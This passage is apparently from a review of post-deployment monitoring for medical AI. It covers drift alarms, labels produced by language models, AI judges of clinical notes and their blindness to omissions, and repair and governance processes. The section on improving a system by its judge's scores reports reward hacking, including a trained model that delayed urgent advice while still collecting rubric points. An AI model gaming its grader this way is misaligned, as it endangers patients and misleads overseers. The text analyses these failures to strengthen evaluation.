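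Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, then testing the model's performance if the change is significant. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, a first stage that tested only the inputs would have been a poor trigger, because the alarms that did occur were unrelated to the decline. The first alarm came while precision was still close to its starting value, so a performance test at that point would probably have found nothing wrong. Dolin and colleagues also include a first-stage test for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but it needs labels, so a hospital can't save all its labels for the second stage.

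Average performance can also hide harm to a small group. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% for a tenth of the patients with a disease and stays at 90% for the rest, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%. Testing that group separately would mean detecting a 30-point fall instead of a 3-point one, but a random sample with 100 diseased patients would include only about ten from the group.

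## Using AI models to grade medical AI in place of experts

Even an efficient sampling plan needs hundreds of expert readings, so developers and some hospitals now get labels from language models. The method depends on whether the system under test reads images or writes text.

For an image reader, a language model can take a label from the radiologist's report:

1. The image reader processes a scan and stores its answer, such as "bleed" or "no bleed".
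2. A radiologist reads the same scan and dictates a report, as she would anyway.
3. A language model reads the report and records whether it describes a bleed.
4. A program compares the two answers and counts the disagreements.

The result is a surrogate label, because it stands in for an expert's direct judgement of the scan. It can be wrong if the radiologist misread the scan or the language model misread the report.

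For a system that writes text, an AI judge (a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria) can grade the text itself:

1. Clinicians write a rubric, with criteria such as "the note records every drug allergy the patient mentioned".
2. The judge receives the transcript, the note and the rubric, and returns a verdict or score for each criterion.
3. Clinicians grade a sample of the same notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares the two.
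4. If the results are good enough, the judge grades the remaining notes by itself.

Some checks don't need a judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a fixed rule can verify dose arithmetic, for instance.

The main argument for using AI judges is cost. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, on generative AI in global health, reports that human assessment cost $5 to $10 per query in recent benchmarking studies. At $5 each, grading every note from a vendor that handles a million encounters a week would cost $5 million a week. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues add that AI judges let developers test far more situations, including conversations in which a simulated patient withholds details to see whether the system asks for them. Clinicians could grade such conversations too, but they couldn't grade thousands of them after every change to the system.

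### Labels from radiology reports

Flanders and colleagues tested surrogate labels on Viz.ai's bleeding detector for head CT scans, described earlier, using 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. Eight open-source language models and GPT-4o each read the summary of every scan's report and answered whether it described a bleed. A consensus label was positive if at least four of the eight open-source models answered yes. The reference standard was two radiologists' reading of 1,490 unambiguous summaries.

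| Source of the label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 85% | 72% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 95% | 38% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 55% | 45% | 0.00 |
| Consensus of the eight | 88% | 37% | 0.26 |

The models often counted a swelling or bruise on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, an error that a clearer prompt might prevent.

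These figures understate how well the models read ordinary reports, because the radiologists reviewed almost only reports on which the consensus and the tool disagreed. This selection especially lowers the measured accuracy of the consensus. The consensus was right on 65% of the reviewed reports, so about a third of the tool's apparent errors were errors in the consensus labels.

The choice of labels also changed the tool's measured performance, although the tool and the scans stayed the same.

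| Labels from | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 53% | 62% |
| All nine models | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| Consensus of the eight | 46% | 74% |

A hospital that switched from GPT-4o's labels to the consensus would see the predictive value jump by 15 points.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one, because the groups' labels correlated better with the tool's answers (0.56 to 0.57, against 0.52 for GPT-4o). But this doesn't show that the labels are right, since labels that copied all of the tool's mistakes would correlate with it perfectly. The comparison with the radiologists favours the best single models, but the sample was unfair to the consensus, so the study doesn't settle the question. The radiologists had also seen the tool's result when they wrote their reports, so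 the reports may repeat some of its errors.

Extraction can work better than this. Flanders and colleagues cite a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, who developed their prompt on a set of reports before using it. GPT-4o missed only one bleed in the 200 reports that experts checked.

### Errors in what a note contains

AI judges of free text are better at catching errors that appear in the text than at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of consultation notes built to differ by a single fact. One note in each pair was faithful to the transcript, and the other either omitted a fact (293 pairs) or contained an added or altered one (202 pairs). A judge graded each note separately, and the researchers measured the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing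 would give 0.5.

The researchers tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. Four of the eight designs showed the pattern.

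| Judge design | Added or altered facts | Omitted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support only, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

All eight designs scored at least 0.79 on added or altered facts. On a separate set of clinical texts in which doctors had marked the errors, the best design found 51% of the flawed texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. That test was harder in one way, because the judge had no source document to compare the text with.

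### Errors of omission

On omitted facts, no design scored above 0.63, even with an intact version of the same note for comparison. A hospital has only the one note. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 notes leave out something that matters. (The total is invented, but the detection rates come from the study.)

| Method | Omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
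| Best ordinary judge, scored | 125 | 553 | 18% |
| Yes-or-no judge, asked eight times | 635 | 2,729 | 19% |
| Fact-by-fact check in several steps | 369 | 230 | 62% |
| Fact-by-fact check in one prompt | 554 | 527 | 51% |

Picking notes at random would be right 15% of the time, so the two ordinary judges hardly help. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text for the model to point to. Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and optimising the prompt with software did not fix this.

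The fact-by-fact methods did better because they replace the question "is anything missing?" with a separate check for each fact. A model lists the facts in the transcript, and then the same model or another one checks whether each fact appears in the note. The better of the two methods still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both did badly when a fact was missing from one section but appeared in another, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the diagnosis mentioned.

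Most of the tests used one GPT-family model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering. A Gemini-family judge found about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so detection on single notes is not near chance for every model. That judge also did much better on added facts than on omissions. The study is a preprint by people who run their own judge, and its alarm thresholds did not carry over to real vendors' notes. But Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a separate study of answers to patients, in which judges were also close to chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

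Doctors miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors. An AI judge misses omissions more than other errors, so a hospital that relied on one could misjudge which faults are common. The statistical corrections for machine labels would still give a valid average, but they would save few expert readings with a judge this weak on omissions.

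### One judge, two instructions

The number of errors an AI judge reports also depends on how strict its instructions are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI judges that included this model decided which were real. The researchers then had the same model rejudge the 1,295 possible errors in a sample of 115 notes, using the same evidence but a different instruction.

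| Instruction to the judge | Errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the error if there is any defensible reason to | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The scribes' notes were identical in both rows, so a hospital's error count could rise eightfold overnight if its vendor rewrote the judge's prompt in this way. The choice of model also mattered, but less. With the strict instruction, a judge from another model family confirmed 17.8% of the errors and flagged 54.8% of the notes.

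Neither instruction gives the true error rate. A physician on the team, who didn't know the judges' verdicts, upheld 20 of 21 errors that the strict procedure had confirmed. The physician thought all nine rejected errors in the sample were real too, though the researchers had picked these from the ones the judges rated important. In this small sample, judges given the strict instruction confirmed few false errors but rejected real ones. A count of a scribe's errors is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's exact instruction, and two counts are comparable only if they used the same one.

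### When 95% agreement means nothing

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system by Gershon and colleagues. The AI judges' ratings agreed with physicians' on a graded safety scale. But when asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their sensitivity for detecting unsafe answers was 11% at best.

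Leniency is one possible explanation. An AI judge can rank answers in the same order as doctors and still pass nearly all of them. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, an AI judge's average scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points above the rheumatologists' on a 1-to-3 scale, but the comparison covered only ten cases.

An AI judge can have high overall agreement with clinicians and still miss every unsafe note. If clinicians find 5 unsafe notes in 100, a judge that passes every note has the same 95% agreement with them as a judge that flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones.

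| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes flagged | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Judge A is useless, yet it agrees with the clinicians exactly as often as Judge B. Cohen's kappa separates the two, because someone who always answers "safe" would reach 95% agreement by chance. Gwet's AC1, another common measure and one that the arthritis study used, estimates chance agreement differently:

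AC1 = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of notes rated unsafe, averaged over the judge and the clinicians. For Judge A, q is 0.025 and e is about 0.05, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement and the useless judge ranks slightly ahead. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore ask for the full two-by-two table, with sensitivity and specificity for each criterion.

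An AI judge's sensitivity to unsafe answers is hard to measure when such answers are rare. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) found too few to estimate sensitivity in two sets that physicians had reviewed. A third set of 72 answers came from cases with degraded information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. The selection ignored the judges' verdicts to avoid biasing the estimate. Physicians could rate 66 of these answers and, by majority, called only six unsafe. Even if a judge flagged all six, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

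Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen of the studies had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges does not necessarily make grading more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written text containing errors that both models fail to recognise. Judges from different model families can also share errors. In the paediatric evaluation, the judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians, and panels from several families matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade-press report on another study, also says a multi-agent judge did not beat the best single one.

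As with the networks that check head CT scans, disagreement within a panel is still useful for finding cases that a clinician should read.

### Improving a system by its judge's scores

An AI judge's scores affect the system it grades when a team uses them to pick a prompt, train the model or decide which notes a clinician reads. Errors that the judge tends to miss can then become more common.

Suppose a developer compares two prompts for a scribe, using a judge that catches 80% of invented facts but only 10% of omissions. To keep the example simple, no note has more than one fault and the judge raises no false alarms. (The numbers are invented.)

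| Per 1,000 notes | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invented fact | 100 | 40 |
| Notes with an omission | 100 | 200 |
| All faulty notes | 200 | 240 |
| Faulty notes the judge reports | 90 | 52 |

The developer would choose prompt B because the judge flags 42% fewer faults, even though B produces 20% more faulty notes. If the developer repeated the comparison with dozens of prompts, or trained the scribe on the judge's scores, the effect could build up without anyone intending it.

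Abou Mrad and colleagues cite two studies that found something similar during training. In *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges with a medical rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness. Both sets of judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show which was right.

The other study, *Scoring higher, answering worse* by Liu and colleagues, trained a model for medical consultations on the sum of its rubric points. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. This is stronger evidence, although neither study measured harm to patients.

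A change can also make a model worse in ways the judge isn't grading. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to check whether they had enough evidence to answer. It reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, so a team that looked only at the first judge's safety score could have adopted a prompt that made some models far less useful.

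Abou Mrad and colleagues list several clinical models that improved on benchmarks after training on an AI judge's scores, and two of the reports included blinded ratings by clinicians. None of the studies prospectively compared judge-made and clinician-made training labels, so nobody knows how much quality is lost, if any, when a judge replaces the clinicians.

### Locking the judge and detecting its drift

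Small changes to a judge can have large effects, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend locking its whole configuration before testing it, including the model version, prompts, rubric, example answers, settings and the rule for combining scores. The test should use that exact configuration on the kind of output the judge will grade.

Planting errors is one way to get enough failures for the test. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) does this with AI agents that work in health records. Its judges grade correct runs, faulty runs and runs with harmless edits. The harmless edits test whether a judge reacts to any change or only to errors. The study also varies whether the judge sees only the final answer or also the agent's steps and the patient data behind them, because an agent can reach a correct answer through unsafe steps.

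A locked judge can still change if its supplier updates or retires the underlying model. To detect this, the hospital can have the judge regrade the fixed set of expert-labelled cases described earlier, and have clinicians review a fresh random sample of notes, including some the judge passed. Comparing the results helps show whether the judge or the notes have changed.

| Result | Likely explanation |
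|---|---|
| The judge reports more faults in old and new notes alike | The judge has changed |
| The judge and the clinicians both find more faults in new notes only | The scribe or the patients have changed |
| The judge's results are steady, but clinicians find more faults in new notes | Faults that the judge misses have become more common |

The fixed set can't reveal the third problem, because it contains no new notes. If the hospital has to switch to a new version of the judge, it can run both versions on the same notes for a while, so that it doesn't mistake a difference between the versions for a change in the scribe.

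### A final test without the judge

A team that used a judge's scores to guide a change can't also use them to prove that the change worked. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparing the new version with the one it would replace, on cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge and should not know which version produced each text or how the judge scored it. The team should also set the success criteria in advance and check separately for harms and for failures in subgroups.

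The optimisation experiments by Fox and colleagues show why the cases must be new. Software rewrote the prompt of their fact-by-fact checker and kept the version that did best on 20 consultations. The new prompt raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 5.2 percentage points on those consultations, but it did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 consultations that the software had never used. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance, so the apparent improvement was probably luck.

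The 47 consultations were informative because the team used them only once, at the end. If a developer revises the system after seeing the final test results and tests it again on the same cases, the developer has begun to optimise towards those cases as well. Clinicians then have to label new ones.

The size of the test should depend on what could go wrong. For a narrow change that the developer can easily reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases followed by a monitored launch. For a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse, they ask for a prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use the system.

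## From a warning sign to repair, revalidation or withdrawal

A monitoring alarm alerts a hospital that something may have changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether patients are at risk. The cause can be ordinary. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It describes an evaluation of a breast-screening AI system in which a minor software update to the mammography equipment altered the images. Recall rates tripled, although the AI system had not changed.

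Suppose this happens at a hospital that reads 500 mammograms a week. Its AI tool normally flags 8% of them, and this week it flagged 24%. (The numbers are invented.)

### Confirming the signal and finding the cause

An analyst first checks whether duplicate records, missing data or chance could explain the alarm. Here the weekly count rose from 40 flags to 120, which is too large a jump to be chance. Chance is harder to rule out in small groups of patients. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the difference between BEACON's AUC in men and in women over 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the difference reached 0.31 in early February 2026, and their CUSUM chart crossed its warning limit. The chart soon fell back, so they attribute the spike to the small number of patients in each period.

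Next, the analyst breaks the flags down by mammography machine, model version, patient age and clinic. If the rise appears only on the two machines updated on Sunday, the update is the likely cause. If the rise began on every machine when a new model version was introduced, that would point to the model. A gradual rise among older patients would suggest a change in who attends. If the flags are steady but clinicians have begun to dismiss them, the change is in the users.

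The steps so far don't require a clinical expert, but a radiologist must read some of the newly flagged images to say whether they look suspicious, and must explain changes in referrals or treatment that the data don't record.

### Protecting patients in the meantime

The hospital may need to act before it knows the cause, as Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends a defined rollback or human-only pathway, so that staff know how to work without the tool. In the mammography example, the hospital could keep using the tool on the unaffected machines and return to ordinary reading for the other two. Rolling back the model wouldn't help, because the model hasn't changed.

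Rotalinti and colleagues propose assessing drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden tripling of flags from a cancer screening tool needs action the same day, while a slow loss of calibration in a scheduling tool can wait for planned maintenance.

| Step | Who can do most of the work | What needs a clinical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | Data analyst | Usually nothing |
| Find the cause | Analyst, IT staff, vendor | Reading sample cases, explaining changes in practice |
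| Protect patients | IT staff | Weighing the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing |
| Repair | IT staff, data scientist or vendor | Choosing thresholds, labelling cases for retraining |
| Revalidate | Data scientist | Providing the reference standard, unless the record already has it |
| Restore or withdraw | Whoever is accountable for the tool | Judging whether the remaining errors are acceptable |

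### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on the cause, and repairs that change more of the system need more evidence before it returns to use.

| Repair | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed | Wrong units, lost values, a new test kit | Stored cases produce their old scores, then a short silent trial |
| Change the threshold | Too many or too few alerts, but ranking is intact | Sensitivity and predictive value at the new threshold |
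| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are wrong, but ranking is intact | Predicted and observed risks agree in cases not used for the correction |
| Retrain | The inputs no longer predict the outcome as they did | Full revalidation on unused cases, including subgroups, then a silent trial |
| Replace | Other repairs have failed | The same evidence as for a first launch |

Rotalinti and colleagues say the mammography case requires a new threshold for the new software version. It is easy to find a threshold that again flags 8% of mammograms, but the flag rate doesn't show whether the tool still finds as many cancers. Suppose that, before the update, the tool flagged 800 of 10,000 mammograms, including 54 of 60 cancers. If the update only raised every score, the new threshold would restore the earlier result. If it also made cancers look more like healthy tissue to the tool, the 800 flags might include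 only 45 cancers, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

Testing for this requires about 96 cancers, which the hospital would need 32 weeks to collect. If the hospital has kept the raw data from earlier examinations, it may be able to reprocess them with the new software and test the tool on known cancers straight away.

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks themselves. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

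logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the old predicted risk and p′ is the corrected one. If b is 1 and a is 0.3, each patient's odds rise by about 35%, so a risk of 10% becomes 13% and a risk of 40% becomes 47%. But if treatment prompted by the model has prevented some outcomes, recalibration will make the risk without that treatment look smaller than it is.

### Why retraining is not a safe default

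Retraining a model without first finding the cause of the problem is risky, though skipping that step can be appealing. If a faulty data feed caused the decline, the new model learns from faulty data and may fail again once somebody fixes the feed. Retraining can also change the output for patients whose results were fine, and if the model has influenced its own training labels, retraining can make it worse.

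*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes repeating both local validation and fine-tuning, a limited form of retraining, and acknowledges that this may take more resources than conventional monitoring. However, a hospital can repeat the validation on schedule and skip the fine-tuning if the model passes.

### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, built AEGIS to make decisions about retrained models explicit. In each round, developers add a batch of expert-labelled data, retrain the model and test it on a fixed set of cases that they never use for training. The software then applies rules in order. In the sepsis test, the main ones were:

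- Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
- Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723.
- Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted.
- Approve it if it passes every check.

The alarm is separate because it monitors the version already in use. It goes off if that version performs badly on the newest data or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A new version can therefore get approval while the alarm indicates that the old one is failing, which is a reason to switch sooner.

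The sepsis test used public data on 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the fixed set.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary data, same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Data from a second hospital | 0.81 | 41% | Approve conditionally | No |
| 7 | Clean data, but training set mixes both hospitals | 0.70 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
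| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.70 | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.82 | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and labels | 0.43 | 100% | Reject | Yes |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules run as intended, not that they would protect patients. The decision in round 8 is also questionable. The model was approved with a sensitivity of 0.697, although round 7 had been sent to clinicians because of a slightly higher sensitivity, 0.702. The paper attributes the approval to a "deferral" of the comparison with the original model, but a hospital might well want a clinician to see a version like this.

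In round 10, the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUC was still 0.91. Its ranking of patients was largely intact, so a new threshold might have restored much of the lost sensitivity. AEGIS adds each batch to the training data regardless of its decision about the model, so a hospital would have to remove the corrupted records itself.

A more realistic test compared batches of patients from the first hospital with batches from the second. At the 30% limit, the drift score detected none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, 11% of its batches of 200 and all of its batches of 500, with no false alarms. Even with 1,000 patients, only 54% of inputs had shifted on average, so drift alone would not set off the alarm after a complete change of hospital.

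### When more training data lowered the score

Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS on 2,601 brain scans, over 12 rounds of retraining a model that outlines tumours. They scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much its outline overlaps with an expert's and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Scans used for training | Score on the fixed set | Score on the new batch | Decision |
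|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.646 | 0.694 | Reject |
| 600 | 0.690 | 0.745 | Approve, with alarm |
| 1,150 | 0.726 | 0.836 | Approve |
| 1,350 | 0.742 | 0.892 | Approve |
| 1,750 | 0.714 | 0.900 | Reject, with alarm |
| 2,150 | 0.707 | 0.931 | Reject |
| 2,401 | 0.698 | not given | Reject |

After 1,350 scans, more training data made the model worse on the fixed set. The data combined scans taken before surgery with scans taken after treatment, and the later batches probably came from a different group than the fixed set. If so, the model got worse on one kind of patient as it improved on the other. A developer who tested it only on new data would have seen scores above 0.9 and missed the decline.

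The rejections could still be wrong for a hospital whose patients now resemble the new batches, because a fixed test set also becomes outdated. The decisions were also close. The first rejected version in this run scored 0.723, which was 0.019 below the best approved one, and the paper shows that a tolerance slightly above 0.019 would have turned all five late rejections into approvals. The totals imply a fixed set of about 200 scans, and scores varied widely between scans, so chance could explain the gap. Afdideh and colleagues recommend tests based on confidence intervals for small samples.

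### PACS-AI's labels, silent trials and logs

Unlike AEGIS, which has run only on stored data, PACS-AI runs inside hospitals. This free, open-source software connects imaging models to a hospital's image archive and shows their results in a viewer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that six Canadian institutions have installed it, four of them mainly to analyse past cases.

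On the platform that Kadoury and colleagues describe, each model has a versioned label stating its intended use, accuracy, known failures and last revalidation date. Clinicians don't see a model's results until it has a label and has passed a silent trial. The platform logs the inputs, outputs, model version and clinicians' responses for every case. If performance differs too much between groups of patients, the model returns to silent testing, and an unresolved problem leads to a rollback. Kadoury and colleagues don't describe an actual rollback, so that step remains unproven.

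A check of the platform's registered models found simpler faults, including missing files and a label that named the wrong type of image. The same model also gave different results at different sites because versions of a standard software library processed images differently. The team now supplies each model with ten benchmark examinations, so a hospital can confirm that its installation reproduces the expected output. This check needs no new expert labels, but it can't show that the expected output is right for current patients.

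At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models completed 515 of 607 jobs over about six weeks. In the log, all 92 failures had the same cause, a study with no suitable angiogram. Clinicians rated 14.9% of reports over 13 weeks, and 498 of the 638 ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. These reasons help staff find faults, but the 78% approval rate isn't an estimate of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others.

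### MedLog, a common record of each use

PACS-AI keeps its own logs, while other products use different formats or keep no logs at all. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog as a common standard. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, the output, the eventual outcome and any feedback. Outcomes and feedback can be added later.

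Such records would let the analyst in the mammography example sort flags by date and model version within minutes. But the analyst would find the cause only if the hospital had also logged the software version of each mammography machine.

| Place and model | Patients | Records | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
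| Ho Chi Minh City, worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
| San Diego, language model for sepsis quality reports | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time |
| New York, missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | For evening visits, the model predicted 31.7% missed, but patients missed 58.5% |

The San Diego figure measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In Ho Chi Minh City, the probable cause, based on the records, was that the training data contained few recovering patients.

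The clearest example of records leading to a repair comes from Bern. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, when doctors are usually already at the bedside. The records confirmed the pattern, and the team stopped notifying doctors of alarms in the first hour. These alarms were about as common in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable, which suggests that they carried little information but doesn't show that blocking them was harmless.

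### Reviewing AI as hospitals review doctors

US hospitals already have a way to check people whose work they can't supervise case by case. When a doctor starts work or takes on a new procedure, colleagues closely examine a number of cases in a focused professional practice evaluation. The hospital then regularly reviews the doctor's results in an ongoing professional practice evaluation, and a worrying result can lead to another focused review. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare monitoring medical AI to this system, though only as an analogy. For an AI that reads retinal photographs, it could mean that ophthalmologists grade several hundred photographs in the first months and a smaller random sample every quarter after that.

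The comparison is useful because it makes review a normal condition of practice rather than a response to complaints. But it fails in three ways. A doctor changes little between reviews, whereas a supplier can replace a hosted model overnight, so every new version should restart the focused review. A model can also make the same mistake at hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Finally, a doctor who hears about an error can learn from it before the next patient, while a locked model will repeat it until somebody changes the software.

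In other respects a model is easier to review than a doctor. A hospital can run the model on the same 500 cases every night, and the model usually handles enough patients for the hospital to estimate its error rate precisely. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also mention routine quality control of imaging equipment, which is a closer match for this repeated testing.

### Who owns each step, and how often to review

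*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. In the mammography example, the data scientist would confirm the signal and test the repair, the IT professional would trace the machine update and switch off the output, and the clinical lead would decide whether to pause the tool and when to bring it back. Someone must also have the authority to stop the tool at night and at weekends.

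Usually, only the vendor can retrain the model in a commercial product. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track drift and system stability, and that hospitals check safety in clinical work. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines expert scoring, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for one AI agent. In *Clinical artificial intelligence*, Mahajan and Bates (2025) suggest a new kind of physician who specialises in clinical AI, as radiologists do in imaging. These specialists could provide the expertise that many hospitals lack, but small hospitals would probably have to share one.

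IHI recommends reviewing higher-risk tools more often. A rough calculation shows what a longer interval costs. If a fault can begin at any time between reviews, the expected number of extra errors before the next review is:

extra errors = cases per week × rise in error rate × weeks between reviews / 2

If a tool reads 500 scans a week, a rise of two percentage points in its error rate causes ten extra errors a week. On average, about 65 extra errors would occur before a quarterly review detected the rise, compared with about 20 if reviews took place every four weeks. Sixty-five errors may be tolerable in a tool that predicts missed appointments, but not in one that reads scans. These figures assume that each review covers enough scans to detect the rise, so frequent reviews of tiny samples won't reduce errors this much. A new scanner or model version should prompt a review whatever the schedule.

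IHI also advises hospitals to set in advance which results will trigger a formal decision on whether to keep a tool. Without such limits, a hospital can keep repairing a tool indefinitely. Withdrawal is reasonable when the tool keeps failing revalidation, when nobody can find the cause of a dangerous error, or when checking the tool costs more than the tool saves. Regulators may also have a say in whether a repaired device returns to use, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* notes that the thresholds for reapproval after an algorithm change remain uncertain.

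### Whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes

None of these projects compared patients' outcomes with and without a monitoring programme. Kadoury and colleagues say that PACS-AI's effect on clinical outcomes has not yet been established. IHI considers patient outcomes the best test of a tool, but its recommendations rest on the experience of the organisations it brought together. It also says that most health systems don't have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively.

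A randomised trial in Bern compares care with and without BEACON's alerts, measuring deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. It can show whether the alerts help patients, but not whether monitoring the model helps them.

A direct trial of monitoring could introduce it at different hospitals in random order. The trial would have to be large, because serious failures may be rare. If one tool in 20 failed each year, 100 hospitals with one tool each would see only about five failures a year in total. Researchers could get some results sooner by planting faults in systems whose outputs clinicians don't see, then timing how long each hospital takes to find and fix them. This would measure how well the monitoring process works, but not how many patients it protects.

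## Who must keep checking, and what regulators ask for

For US hospitals, most of the monitoring described so far is voluntary. The legal duties fall mainly on manufacturers, and only for software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must show that its finished device is safe and effective, then control and document later changes. The FDA reviews the evidence before launch and can act against manufacturers that break the rules. Hospitals choose the tools, and clinicians are responsible for how they use the output.

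This division doesn't settle who must notice that a tool has got worse, and the vendor, the hospital and the clinician could each reasonably assume that somebody else is watching. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should release products that keep working well but that, in her experience, they don't always. She also expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly. The vendor knows the model but may see little of a hospital's data. The hospital has the patients' outcomes but usually can't inspect or change the model. A clinician sees too few cases to notice sensitivity falling from 90% to 80%.

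US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. But if a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a bleed, the staff will probably attribute the miss to human error, so they may never report the tool's part in it.

### Tools outside device law

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. These criteria concern what a clinician can check, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they could have checked it.

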